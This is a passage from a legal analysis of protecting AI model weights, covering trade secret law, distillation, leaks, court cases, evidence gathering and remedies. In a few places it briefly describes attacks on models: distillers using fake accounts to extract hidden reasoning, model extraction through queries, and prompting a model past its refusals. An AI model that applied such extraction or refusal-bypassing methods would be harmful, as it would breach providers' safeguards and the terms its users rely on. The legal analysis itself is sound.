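Henderson and Lemley see distillation in much the same way, because here too a company would be suing over copies of text it does not own. They also rely on *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which federal judge William Alsup in California stopped the social network X from using its terms against a company that had collected public posts. He objected that X would be creating a private copyright system over its users' writing, with no room for fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

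A ban on training competing models is the term most likely to fail. It raises a competition problem as well as a preemption one. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but US courts are more suspicious of a deal that requires the customer not to compete. A promise to pay is much more likely to be enforced, and a ban on commercial use may benefit from resembling one. Bans on impersonation or malicious code also have a fair chance, since they protect people from harm and don't simply control copying. Naming rules are more vulnerable to preemption because they concern how people copy and display the model.

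Henderson and Lemley call bans on competition "noxious" and want them to fail, but they concede that some terms may be enforceable against a user who really agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had sued over its terms. They suggested this was because AI companies train on text from websites whose terms may forbid it, so a win could later be used against them.

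The firm's licence to the hospital software vendor is safer than any website's terms. Alsup wrote that he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". The firm and the vendor negotiated their licence, and the vendor received a file it could not have obtained otherwise and presumably paid for it.

### What counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law suits weights better than copyright does, because it does not require an author. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), in section 1839 of title 18, cover nearly every kind of business and technical information, including formulas, programs and codes. Such information is a trade secret if it meets two requirements:

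- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and
- it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

A model instruction for juries, the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, puts part of this more simply by requiring the information to be "actually secret".

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret similarly. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The first requirement applies to the information as a whole or to the "precise configuration" of its components,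 so a secret can consist of parts that are known separately. A weights file can therefore be secret although any single number in it is unremarkable, and even if a published paper describes the model's architecture and training method.

Which precautions are reasonable depends on the circumstances. Chambers lists encryption, different levels of access, monitoring for attempts to extract the model, rules for staff who leave, and confidentiality agreements. The firm should have had the vendor agree to keep the file confidential, limit the number of people who could open it, and delete it when the licence ended. If the firm had emailed the weights to every hospital that asked for a trial, a court might find that they were no longer secret. A leak does not by itself prove that the precautions were inadequate, since the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. A planted mark helps to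 trace a copy but does not prevent access, so it would be a poor substitute for a locked server.

The owner must also prove misappropriation. Under the US definitions, a person misappropriates a secret if they acquire it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. They also misappropriate it if they disclose or use it in breach of a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. The employee who sold the firm's weights clearly did this. A rival that paid for them also misappropriated them, because inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy is improper. xAI's lawsuits over departing employees, which the next section covers, rest on this kind of claim.

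A licensee may also be liable if it puts the model into a second product that its contract does not allow. This breaks a duty to limit the use of the secret, so the owner can add a trade secret claim to its contract claim. The EU directive also makes such use unlawful. It extends to goods whose design or functioning benefits significantly from a secret that someone used unlawfully, if the seller knew or should have known about the unlawful use. That could help the owner against a competitor that has trained the weights further until they no longer match the original, although a court would have to accept that an online service counts as "goods".

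### After a leak

Once a model's weights are public, they may lose their trade secret protection. The insider who leaked them remains liable because the weights were secret at the time. Whether anyone else is liable depends on how far the file has spread and what that person knew.

Suppose somebody posts the firm's weights on a forum, says they came from the vendor's server, and forty people download them before the site removes the post. Those forty had reason to know the source had no right to share the file. The firm can argue that the weights are still secret, since most people in the industry do not have them and a stolen file is not a proper means of getting them. A year later, with thousands of copies on torrents, this argument would probably fail, even against a company that knew where the file came from, because knowing about a theft creates liability only if the information is still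 a trade secret.

An early warning can help the owner because both laws consider what a person knew at the time of use. A company that downloads a renamed copy in good faith may become liable if it keeps using the copy after the owner tells it where the copy came from. Under US law, someone who learns a secret by accident or mistake is liable only if they discover the mistake before materially changing their position, for example by rebuilding a product around the file.

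The owner should therefore write quickly to the sites that host the file and to any company it knows is using it. Mistral's chief executive responded to the miqu upload with a joke, which would have been evidence against the company if it had later claimed to be keeping the model secret.

Weights that the owner published itself do not qualify as trade secrets. Moonshot cannot claim the weights of Kimi K3 as a secret after releasing them for anyone to download, though it can still protect its training data, its methods and any unreleased versions. The first LLaMA was a harder case. Meta sent it only to researchers who had applied, so whether the weights were still secret before they leaked would depend on how many people had the file and what they had promised.

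### Whether distillation is reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a product works by studying it. The United States Code expressly excludes it from the improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A competitor that pays for access to a model, queries it and builds a rival product from what it learns seems to be doing much the same thing.

*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), written by a practising lawyer, lists several arguments for owners. One is that a customer who buys a machine owns it and may take it apart, whereas a customer of an AI company receives only the model's answers. On this view, the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner chose to keep on its own servers. Another is that the distiller accepted terms that forbid training a competing model.

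Tishler's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a website that anyone could visit. Although no single quote was secret, the appeals court held that taking so many by machine might be improper, because the owner had given people permission to look up only as many quotes as a human could.

Distillation differs from the Compulife case in what the defendant obtains. The quotes came from Compulife's database, so anyone who collected enough of them had a large part of it. A distiller gets none of the owner's weights and instead trains different ones that produce similar answers. The owner therefore has to describe the secret as something more general, such as the model's skill at programming, but every customer can observe that skill. If the competitor had recovered actual weights through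 queries, as in model extraction, the owner could identify a specific secret, but that attack is even closer to traditional reverse engineering.

The argument from the terms of service is uncertain because US courts disagree about whether a contract may forbid reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley argue that state trade secret law avoids a conflict with federal patent and copyright law partly because it allows reverse engineering. If a company's terms of service could turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation, that conflict would return.

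How the distiller got the answers may matter more. The US definition of improper means includes misrepresentation, and some of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described used false identities. The hidden reasoning that OpenAI says operators extracted from its models is a much better candidate for a trade secret than ordinary answers, because OpenAI tries to keep it from everyone. A claim limited to hidden reasoning obtained through fake accounts would have a definite secret and a recognised improper means, while a claim over ordinary answers to a customer who used its real name would have neither. Even in the stronger case, the defendant would argue that a secret anyone can extract with clever prompts is not well protected.

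EU law gives more weight to the contract. The EU directive allows people to study and test a product that is public or lawfully in their possession, unless a legally valid duty limits this. Its preamble confirms that a contract can exclude reverse engineering, though other laws may limit such contracts. One such limit applies to software. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* cites a 2012 ruling in which the EU's highest court held that a lawful user may observe, study and test a program to understand the ideas behind it. It is not clear that this freedom covers training a competing model on the original model's answers.

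The directive also makes it unlawful to acquire a secret in ways contrary to "honest commercial practices", so what other companies do could matter. A defendant would probably quote Elon Musk, who testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Musk also called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler points out that validation and training can produce very similar queries, and the owner's logs may not show which one a company was doing.

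No published decision had settled any of this when Tishler wrote in May 2026. In the US, the reverse engineering defence seems to be the stronger argument if no deception or hidden material is involved.

### Other rights that could fill the gaps

Unfair competition law is the most natural basis for a claim that a rival is free-riding on someone else's investment. In the US it adds little, because copyright law preempts most such claims about copying. Some European countries have laws against "parasitic copying", according to the directive's preamble, and these might cover a third party who sells a leaked model once it is no longer secret. In *Douyin v. Yiruike*, discussed in the next section, a Chinese court protected a model under unfair competition law.

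The main US computer-access law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who get into systems or files that are off limits to them. It covers an outside hacker who steals weights, and probably a reseller who uses stolen API keys. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that misusing access one already has does not violate the Act, so it does not cover an engineer who was allowed to open the weights file and then leaked it, or a customer who merely breaks the terms of service. Henderson and Lemley think it also does not cover someone who uses prompts to get an answer the model was trained to refuse, though other scholars disagree.

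A separate US law forbids breaking digital locks, but only those that protect copyrighted works. In the Copyright Office's view, bypassing a model's safety training does not count as breaking such a lock. An owner could also sue for trespass, arguing that the distiller interfered with the owner's servers. But California's highest court has required actual harm to the computer or its operation, so ordinary queries would rarely be enough.

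A patent could be enforced against people who have no contract with the model's owner, and unlike a trade secret, it would survive a leak. It can apply even to a model whose weights are public, unless the model's licence also grants patent rights, as Apache 2.0 does. But a patent has to cover an invention. Chambers considers weights alone unlikely to qualify in the US, and a US appeals court has held that applying standard machine learning to a new field is not enough. In Europe, a model can contribute to a patent if it helps to solve a technical problem.

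The UK Supreme Court has made the first test for patenting a neural network easier to pass. It classed a neural network as a program but held that the exclusion of programs "as such" does not apply to an invention that uses any hardware, and it sent the application back for the remaining tests. To get a patent, an owner must apply early and publish how the invention works. A distiller may avoid the patent by reaching similar results with a different architecture and training method. A patent would be worth having for the clinical firm only if the firm had invented something more specific than a model trained on medical texts.

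### Routes and rights compared

The table applies the three main rights under US law to each route of loss.

| Who did what | Contract | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider leaked secret weights | Strong: the insider normally signed a duty of secrecy | Uncertain: weights may have no human author | Strong, if the owner took reasonable precautions |
| A stranger downloaded the leak | Unavailable: the stranger agreed to nothing | Uncertain, for the same reason | Uncertain: it depends on how far the file has spread and what the stranger knew |
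| A licensee broke a private licence | Strong: both sides negotiated the terms | Uncertain: a condition needs a copyright behind it | Strong, if the weights are still secret and the licence limits their use |
| A user broke the public licence of an open-weight model | Uncertain: the user may not have accepted it, and copyright law may preempt it | Uncertain for the weights, strong for hand-written code | Unavailable: the owner published the weights |
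| A competitor built on weights it knew to be stolen | Unavailable, unless the competitor also signed something | Uncertain: weights may have no human author | Strong while the weights remain secret |
| A competitor distilled the model as a customer | Uncertain: courts may refuse to enforce a ban on competing | Unavailable: the owner has no copyright in the answers | Uncertain: weak for ordinary answers, better for hidden reasoning obtained by deception |

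## What courts have decided and on what evidence

In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the owner of a copied AI model under unfair competition law, without relying on contract, copyright or trade secret law. It did so partly because the defendant could not show how it had made its own model. In the US, Elon Musk's xAI lost a trade secret case against OpenAI in 2026 before the court considered what was in OpenAI's systems.

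### Douyin v. Yiruike

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced an effect that redraws a user's face as a comic-book character while the user is filming. On 4 August the company Yiruike launched a similar effect in its app B612. Douyin's operator sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

The operator first had to show that it had made something worth protecting. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the operator had trained the model on artists' hand-drawn characters and matching data from real people, and had kept adjusting the architecture and parameters.

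The next issue was whether Yiruike had used that model. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases published by a Communist Party office in Beijing, describes how technical experts compared the two effects. The pictures had the same overall style, small details and flaws. The models also matched closely in structure, resolution, activation functions (the formulas that determine how strongly a unit responds) and the data of their convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns.

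Yiruike replied that it had hired another company to develop the effect independently. The judges required Yiruike to prove this, but it produced no valid records of the development, the training data or the adjustments.

The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model directly. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court relied on Yiruike's opportunity to get the model, the similarity of the two models and the lack of proof that Yiruike had worked independently. Yiruike saved the time and money needed to draw the training pictures and train a model, and began competing for the same users within weeks. The court held that this violated Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on honesty and business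 ethics.

The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about $220,000 in total, and dismissed the other claims. The appeal court upheld that judgment on 31 March 2025, and it is now final. Douyin's copyright claim failed, but in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, an article on property rights in model parameters, Liao (2026) complains that the court did not fully discuss whether copyright or another specialised law could cover the parameters.

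In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court put the ruling on a list of typical cases, which it publishes so that lower courts apply the law consistently. Song Yushui, the Beijing court's vice-president, said the ruling had filled a gap in the protection of AI (Cao, 2026, *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*).

### What the layer comparison could prove

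The word "parameters" usually means the weights a model learns in training. Liao points out that the court used it for something else. The court's examples were all settings that engineers choose before training begins: the number of input and output channels in a convolutional layer, the size of the kernel (a small grid of weights that moves across the image), how far the kernel moves at each step, the padding at the image's edges, and whether the layer adds a constant.

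Suppose a layer has kernels of 3 by 3, takes in 64 channels and puts out 128. An engineer can type those settings in a few seconds. Training then has to find the weights:

3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728

Two separate training runs would not produce the same 73,728 weights, but two engineers could easily choose the same settings, since 3-by-3 kernels are very common. If the experts compared only settings, the match showed that the two models had the same design. Yiruike could have copied that design without copying the weights, or both companies could have taken it from the same public model. Yiruike argued that Douyin's model came from open-source work and that Douyin had trained it unlawfully, but the court rejected both arguments for lack of proof.

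The flaws in the pictures are better evidence that Yiruike took something produced by training. But a model trained on Douyin's pictures would probably learn their flaws too. Liao cites a technical commentator who suspected Yiruike of this kind of training, called distillation. An expert opinion in the case instead supported the view that Yiruike could have extracted the model from Douyin's app, which placed a copy on each user's phone. Matching the learned weights unit by unit, as Zhu and colleagues did with language models, would have been a good way to tell extraction from distillation.

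The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the ruling against a distiller. Liao argues that if Yiruike had only distilled the model, the court protected more than the model's parameters. Even extracting the model may not have been wrongful in itself, because taking apart an app that anyone can download may count as reverse engineering. A trade secret claim would have met the same objection, and Douyin would also have had to explain how a model on its customers' phones was still secret.

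Article 2 is also a poor fit for some kinds of leak. An owner has to show that the defendant's conduct caused it competitive harm. Liao doubts that an owner could show this against a hacker who breaks into a model to show off, or a company that adapts a comic-effect model for medical images. Liao would prefer a separate statute that gave developers a ten-year right to stop others from copying or using their weights, but not from distilling their models.

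The official collection warns judges against using unfair competition law as a catch-all. It says similarities that result from research on public technology or from lawful improvements should remain legal. To apply that advice, a judge needs evidence that distinguishes such similarities from copying, and matching layer settings are rather weak evidence of this.

### Making the defendant prove its own work

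Yiruike lost partly because it had no development records. Chinese trade secret law has a formal rule with a similar effect. Zhao and Jiang explain in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) that once an owner shows access and substantial similarity, the defendant has to disprove infringement, because thieves work in secret and full proof would otherwise be "unduly difficult" for the owner. If the evidence points strongly to several defendants acting together, the court reduces the owner's burden further, and each defendant has to prove that it took no part.

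The Supreme People's Court applied the rule to an AI product in 2025. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (Wu and Zheng, 2026), a note from the law firm Han Kun, describes the case. The owner's product recognises where a child's fingertip is pointing and reads out the text there. The owner claimed two trade secrets, its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images. Its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and it controlled access to the code and data through GitLab, a system for managing software projects.

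The company's chief technology officer left and founded a competitor, and three of the main developers followed. Less than two months after its founding, the competitor was supplying fingertip recognition for another company's learning tablet. The competitor said it had started from open-source code and done the rest itself.

The owner could not get the competitor's source code, so the court compared what the two products did. It found that both products perceived, identified and interpreted the same things in closely matching steps. The owner had taken a year and five months to develop its technology, and the court thought it contrary to ordinary experience that a new company could do the same from scratch in under two months. The former employees had also had access to the code and images. The burden of proof therefore shifted to the competitor, which could not adequately document its development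 or the lawful origin of its training data. The court changed the lower court's judgment and held the competitor and the four former employees jointly liable.

The time comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. People who have spent seventeen months building a system know which approaches fail, and they may lawfully use their general skill in a new job, so they could build a second version faster without taking any files. Similar function is also weak evidence, because any two competent fingertip readers do much the same thing.

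The missing records are more persuasive. A company that collects and labels even 100,000 images leaves invoices, payroll entries and dated folders, and training a model generates logs. An honest competitor could have submitted some of these as evidence. The rule is harsher on a small developer that worked independently but kept poor records, especially if it had hired the owner's former employees.

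The rule could help the firm in the hypothetical case if it sued in China. The firm could show that its model had been on the vendor's servers, but it would still have to connect the rival to them, perhaps through an employee who had moved from one company to the other. The rival would then have to produce its training records.

A Shenzhen court held that an owner's selection of public models was a trade secret, in a case about a news app's recommendation algorithm. Wu and Zheng call the case the first in China to protect an algorithm as a trade secret. All the component models were public, but the owner had tested thousands of combinations to decide which to use and how much importance to give each. The court rejected a defence similar to one the rival could raise, that nothing built from public parts can be secret. An owner relying on its selection needs its test results and records of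 its choices, so it should keep them from the start.

In another Chinese case, the owner of a dataset won even though it had already published the part that was copied. The owner had recorded 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin for training AI, and another company offered 200 hours of the recordings on its website to attract registered users. The trial court treated the recordings as a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because the owner's website had already told the public where to download those 200 hours, but it still held the other company liable under Article 2, partly because that company had ignored the open-source terms. According to the official collection, compliance with such terms is an important sign of whether a company has followed the business ethics of the data industry. The owner received 100,000 yuan, plus 2,300 yuan in costs. The developer of an open-weight model might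 make the same argument in China against a competitor that broke its licence, even if copyright does not protect the weights.

### United States v. Ding

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had stolen information other than model weights while working at the company.

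According to the indictment, Ding began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied text from the files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Google did not notice at the time. In December 2023 it learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the uploads.

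The files described the chips in Google's data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together. None of the trade secrets in the indictment was a set of model weights. The case mainly shows owners how network records can prove a theft long after it happened. Ding's method would not have worked for weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too large to paste into a notes program, but other ways of copying a file also leave records.

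US law makes it a crime to copy or upload a trade secret without permission if the person has the required intent, so the prosecutors did not have to prove that any company had built a product with the files. For economic espionage, the person must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls.

### xAI v. Li and xAI v. OpenAI

An owner who sues the insider's new employer has to prove more. xAI sued Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and separately sued OpenAI. According to an article by Tishler for her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code base to a personal cloud account, and that another employee, Fraiture, had copied source code and internal documents to his own device before he joined OpenAI. Neither allegation mentioned stolen weights.

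On 24 February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had instead pointed to eight employees who moved there at about the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI filed a revised complaint, which the judge dismissed on 15 June without leave to amend, ending the case in the trial court. She did so because xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees (Moreno, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, 2026).

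At this stage a US judge does not weigh evidence, but assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. The dismissal therefore means that xAI's account, even if every fact in it was true, would not have been enough against OpenAI. It does not establish that the employees were innocent or that OpenAI's systems contain nothing from xAI.

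Suppose an engineer did upload the code to his own account and then joined OpenAI. He might have wanted a work sample for later job applications, planned to use the code without telling OpenAI, or given it to his new manager, who knew where it came from. Only the last possibility clearly involves OpenAI, and the upload is consistent with all three. Eight people leaving for the same competitor is suspicious if they all took files, but leading AI companies often recruit from each other.

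According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged nothing that plausibly suggested OpenAI had encouraged the copying, and it did not allege that OpenAI had received the files or built them into anything. A message in which a recruiter asked for the code would have helped show encouragement, and a record of the files on an OpenAI computer would have helped show receipt. An owner will rarely have either before it sues, unless the employee used the owner's equipment to send the files. The owner needs the defendant's records to make its accusation plausible, but it ordinarily gets them only after the judge accepts that the accusation is plausible.

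The Chinese rule on burden of proof would ease this problem, but xAI's claim might still have failed under it. xAI could have shown that former employees had access to its code. It would also have needed to show that the code was substantially similar to something at OpenAI, and both companies making chatbots would hardly be enough.

### Indirect evidence that a rival used what it took

Tishler believes it would have been even harder for xAI to show that its code shaped a particular model, a question the court never reached. xAI might have failed even if it had found its code at OpenAI, because developers themselves cannot fully explain how their models work.

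That problem is much less serious for stolen weights, because an examiner can compare the two files without knowing what any unit does. Stolen source code or training methods may leave no trace in a model that an examiner could compare this way. On this point, an owner whose weights have leaked is in a better position than xAI if it can get the rival's file.

Before then, it has to rely on signs visible from outside. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car developer accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. WeRide could not compare the code at that stage. Its expert said nobody could have independently developed the driving skills AllRide demonstrated only ten weeks after the former employee's last day at WeRide.

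The expert also noticed that AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide had. Most companies put it on the front bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that roof position. The judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial.

The radar's position is probably the stronger clue. Experience can make an engineer faster, but it would not by itself explain putting the radar in an unusual place that suits someone else's code.

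Shared mistakes can also be evidence of copying. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a judge let a claim over design software proceed because Autodesk alleged that the two programs had "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs" that only copying could explain. The clinical firm could make a similar argument about the misread abbreviation, but both models might have learned a single mistake from the same textbook. The firm's case would be stronger if the two models shared twenty unusual mistakes that no other medical model makes.

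Names and labels can also reveal copying, as the identifier in Cursor's traffic did. In a case about industrial compressors, translated by China IP Law Update, the owner explained how the codes in eight of the defendants' product documents corresponded to its own secret design data. The defendants could not say why they used the same naming system. The Supreme People's Court also found that the owner's design software and data worked only with each other, so the defendants could not have used one without the other. It ordered them to pay 166 million yuan. The owner had unusually good evidence, however, including records from the police and market regulators and an earlier admission by the defendants.

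The second finding could matter for AI models whose weights run only with the owner's unpublished program. Evidence that a rival uses that program is also evidence that the rival has the weights. Most models, however, run on standard software, which a rival could use without having the owner's weights.

Patent applications can also be evidence. In *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022), the claim rested partly on patent applications the defendant filed in a closely related field after the alleged theft. Beck Reed Riden recommends having experts study a suspect's products, papers and patents before filing a lawsuit, but cautions that AI companies release new abilities so often that a sudden improvement is hard to interpret.

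### Getting the rival's weights examined

If the complaint survives, a US owner can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material, to ask for the suspect model's weights. The owner should also ask for earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which would be closer to whatever the rival started from, and for the training logs, which would show whether training began from random numbers.

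Some of this evidence may be gone by then. Companies routinely delete old checkpoints to save space, and a guilty company also has reason to delete them to hide what it did. Beck Reed Riden therefore advises an owner to demand, no later than the day it sues, that the other side preserve its engineering records, development history and messages about technical decisions.

The owner must also say exactly what its secret is, and more and more US courts expect this in the complaint. An owner cannot simply claim everything its model does. A company alleging theft of know-how may find this difficult, but a stolen weights file is easy to identify because the owner can give its name, date and hash without revealing any weights.

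The rival will probably object that its own weights are a trade secret, which is a reasonable concern because the owner is usually a competitor. US judges address this with protective orders that limit who may see the material and what they may do with it. For the most sensitive files, an order often allows access only to outside lawyers and independent experts, not to the other company's engineers. In software cases, the expert commonly reads the code on a computer with no internet connection. The same arrangement could work for weights, although the computer would need enough memory to hold both models.

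The European Union's trade secrets directive also allows courts to restrict access, but they must admit at least one person from each party as well as its lawyers. A European owner could therefore send one of its own engineers, but would have to let its rival do the same.

A neutral expert would reduce the risk to both sides. US federal judges can appoint their own expert but seldom do. Each company could give its weights to the expert, who would run a test both had agreed on, report the score and delete the files. Comparing weights suits this arrangement because the calculation is short and the expert does not need to understand either company's business.

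Before deciding *Douyin v. Yiruike*, the judge also studied technical papers and held a seminar with AI specialists and engineers from the industry, which helped the judge understand how such models work.

A defendant may refuse to hand over evidence. When a Beijing court set damages of 5 million yuan in a case about copied short videos, it took into account the defendant's refusal to produce its records of views and income. A court could likewise count a refusal to produce model weights against a defendant, particularly if the court had offered to keep them confidential. Without that offer, the refusal would be weaker evidence, because an innocent company also has good reason to keep its model from a competitor.

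### How a judge might treat a fingerprint test

The judges in *Douyin*, the fingertip case and *WeRide* relied on similar products, suspicious timing and missing records. Researchers' statistical tests would be a different kind of evidence, and an owner in a US federal court would first have to persuade the judge to admit them.

The party that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a drug caused birth defects, judges consider whether the method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists in the field accept it. Judges may weigh these factors differently from case to case.

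The shuffling test of Zhu and colleagues would stand up well to questions about error because it gives a calculated probability. Tests that only query the suspect model depend on error rates that researchers measured on particular collections of models. Those collections might not include any medical models, and the rival's lawyer would ask about that.

Research groups disagree about which planted marks survive further training. A lawyer could use that disagreement to attack the whole method, but it is about copies that a test misses. If the owner recorded its questions before release and the rival's model gives the secret replies, it hardly matters that another copy might have lost them.

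These tests lack the settled standards that DNA profiling has. Two experts could run the same test with different thresholds, each citing a published paper, and reach opposite conclusions.

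## What an owner can obtain after a leak or breach

An owner that discovers a leak should save the evidence before accusing anyone, because the other side can delete much of it within minutes. Without going to court, the owner can then close accounts, audit a licensee and ask websites to remove the file. Courts can order searches, deletion and payment. In 2026 the US government also threatened sanctions against foreign companies that distil American models.

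### Saving the evidence

Suppose the firm in the hypothetical case hears that an employee of the vendor sold the firm's weights to the rival. The firm should stop the automatic deletion of its logs and copy them to a place its ordinary administrators can't reach, in case one of them was involved. If someone has posted the weights online, the firm should download the file and record the address, the time and the file's hash. If the file is a torrent, the firm should switch off uploading so that it doesn't spread its own secret. If the rival is using the model in its app, the firm should ask the app its test questions and keep the dated answers before sending a lawyer's letter, because the rival may replace the model as soon as it gets one.

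*Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, advises companies to review access logs, browser history and network traffic before a suspected employee learns of the investigation. Some of the best evidence may be on an outside platform, such as the employee's personal account with an AI service. The company can demand that the platform preserve it, or ask a judge for an emergency order before the employee deletes the account.

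Quinn Emanuel is mostly concerned with employees who question a company's own AI assistant over many sessions and assemble the answers later. Alerts for large downloads miss this. An employee couldn't steal a model's weights this way but could take the methods used to train it, so an investigator should look at the whole series of questions.

### Cutting off access and auditing a licensee

An owner that hosts its own model can close a suspect's accounts at once. This may not achieve much against an organised distiller, because the Chinese companies' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Providers have therefore also changed what an account can extract. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a new Anthropic safeguard that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes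 the model's reasoning harder to extract.

Some evidence suggests that such safeguards work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. This is weak evidence, since large models run late for many reasons.

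The owner can't disable a model file on a customer's server unless the owner built in a licence check. It can stop sending updates, demand deletion and use any audit clause in the contract. A useful audit clause lets an independent auditor inspect access logs, the list of machines holding the file, user counts and revenue. If the clause requires thirty days' notice, a dishonest licensee can use that time to hide evidence of misuse.

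The owner should be cautious about terminating the contract. Many licences give the other side time to correct a breach first, and an owner that terminates without good grounds may itself be in breach. If its main evidence is a fingerprint test, it is safer to suspend access while an auditor inspects the servers, provided the contract allows it.

### Takedown notices

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts users' files can avoid liability for their infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a proper notice. The sender must identify the copyrighted work and the file, and state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. The penalty of perjury doesn't apply to the claim that the file infringes,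 but a sender who knowingly makes that claim falsely can owe damages and legal fees.

This complicates notices about weights, which copyright may not cover. No US court has settled the question, so an owner can honestly believe that it has a copyright. That belief would be harder to defend if its own lawyers had advised otherwise. A notice about hand-written code or documentation in the same folder is safer, but the site might then remove only those files and leave the weights.

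The uploader can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. Unless the owner sues, the site must then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days to keep its protection against the uploader's claims. If the owner does sue, it must defend its copyright in court, and for a work of US origin it generally needs to have registered the copyright first.

US trade secret law has no equivalent takedown procedure. The owner can ask the site to remove the file, and the site may do so under its own rules, but a US law shields websites from many claims over what users post. The EU's Digital Services Act is more helpful because its notices cover all illegal content. The sender must give reasons and the content's exact location, and state a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. China's Civil Code requires a notice to include preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity,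 and makes the sender liable for harm caused by a mistaken notice.

By sending a copyright notice, an owner also confirms that the file is genuine. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so if few people have noticed the leak, the owner should weigh the benefit of quick removal against the attention the notice could attract.

### What courts can order

US judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the owner must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. In the UK, an owner needs a serious case and usually has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The EU's trade secrets directive allows interim bans on using or disclosing a secret, which lapse if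 the owner doesn't sue in time. Chinese courts can also order a company to stop before a lawsuit begins, and must decide urgent cases within 48 hours. An owner that has known of the leak for six months will struggle to show urgency in any of these courts.

A court can also order that evidence be secured. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows seizure without notice in "extraordinary circumstances", when the defendant would probably hide or destroy the material if warned. Officers carry out the seizure, the owner's staff may not take part, and the judge must hold a hearing within seven days. A UK search order requires the defendant to let in the owner's lawyers, supervised by an independent solicitor. In China, a court can preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear. EU countries have their own procedures, such as France's orders for gathering evidence before a lawsuit. For a model of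 several terabytes, copying the disks is usually more practical than removing the servers, and it lets an innocent company keep working.

After a full trial, courts in all four places can order a defendant to stop using the secret and return or delete the files. The order should list backups, training checkpoints and copies held by cloud hosts, since the defendant could otherwise dispute whether "the model" includes them.

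Courts are more careful about former employees. Under the federal trade secrets law, a US judge can't simply forbid someone to take a job, and any conditions must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. The EU directive likewise protects experience and skills that employees gained honestly. UK courts sometimes grant a "springboard" injunction, which restricts a former employee or competitor long enough to cancel an unfair head start. In China, a non-compete agreement can bind senior or technical staff for up to two years if the employer pays them during that time. The firm would find it easier to justify barring its former engineer from working on clinical models for six months than from working for the rival.

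### Destroying a derived model

The case is harder when the rival has trained the model further. Deleting the original file wouldn't help the firm much if the rival could keep the further-trained version.

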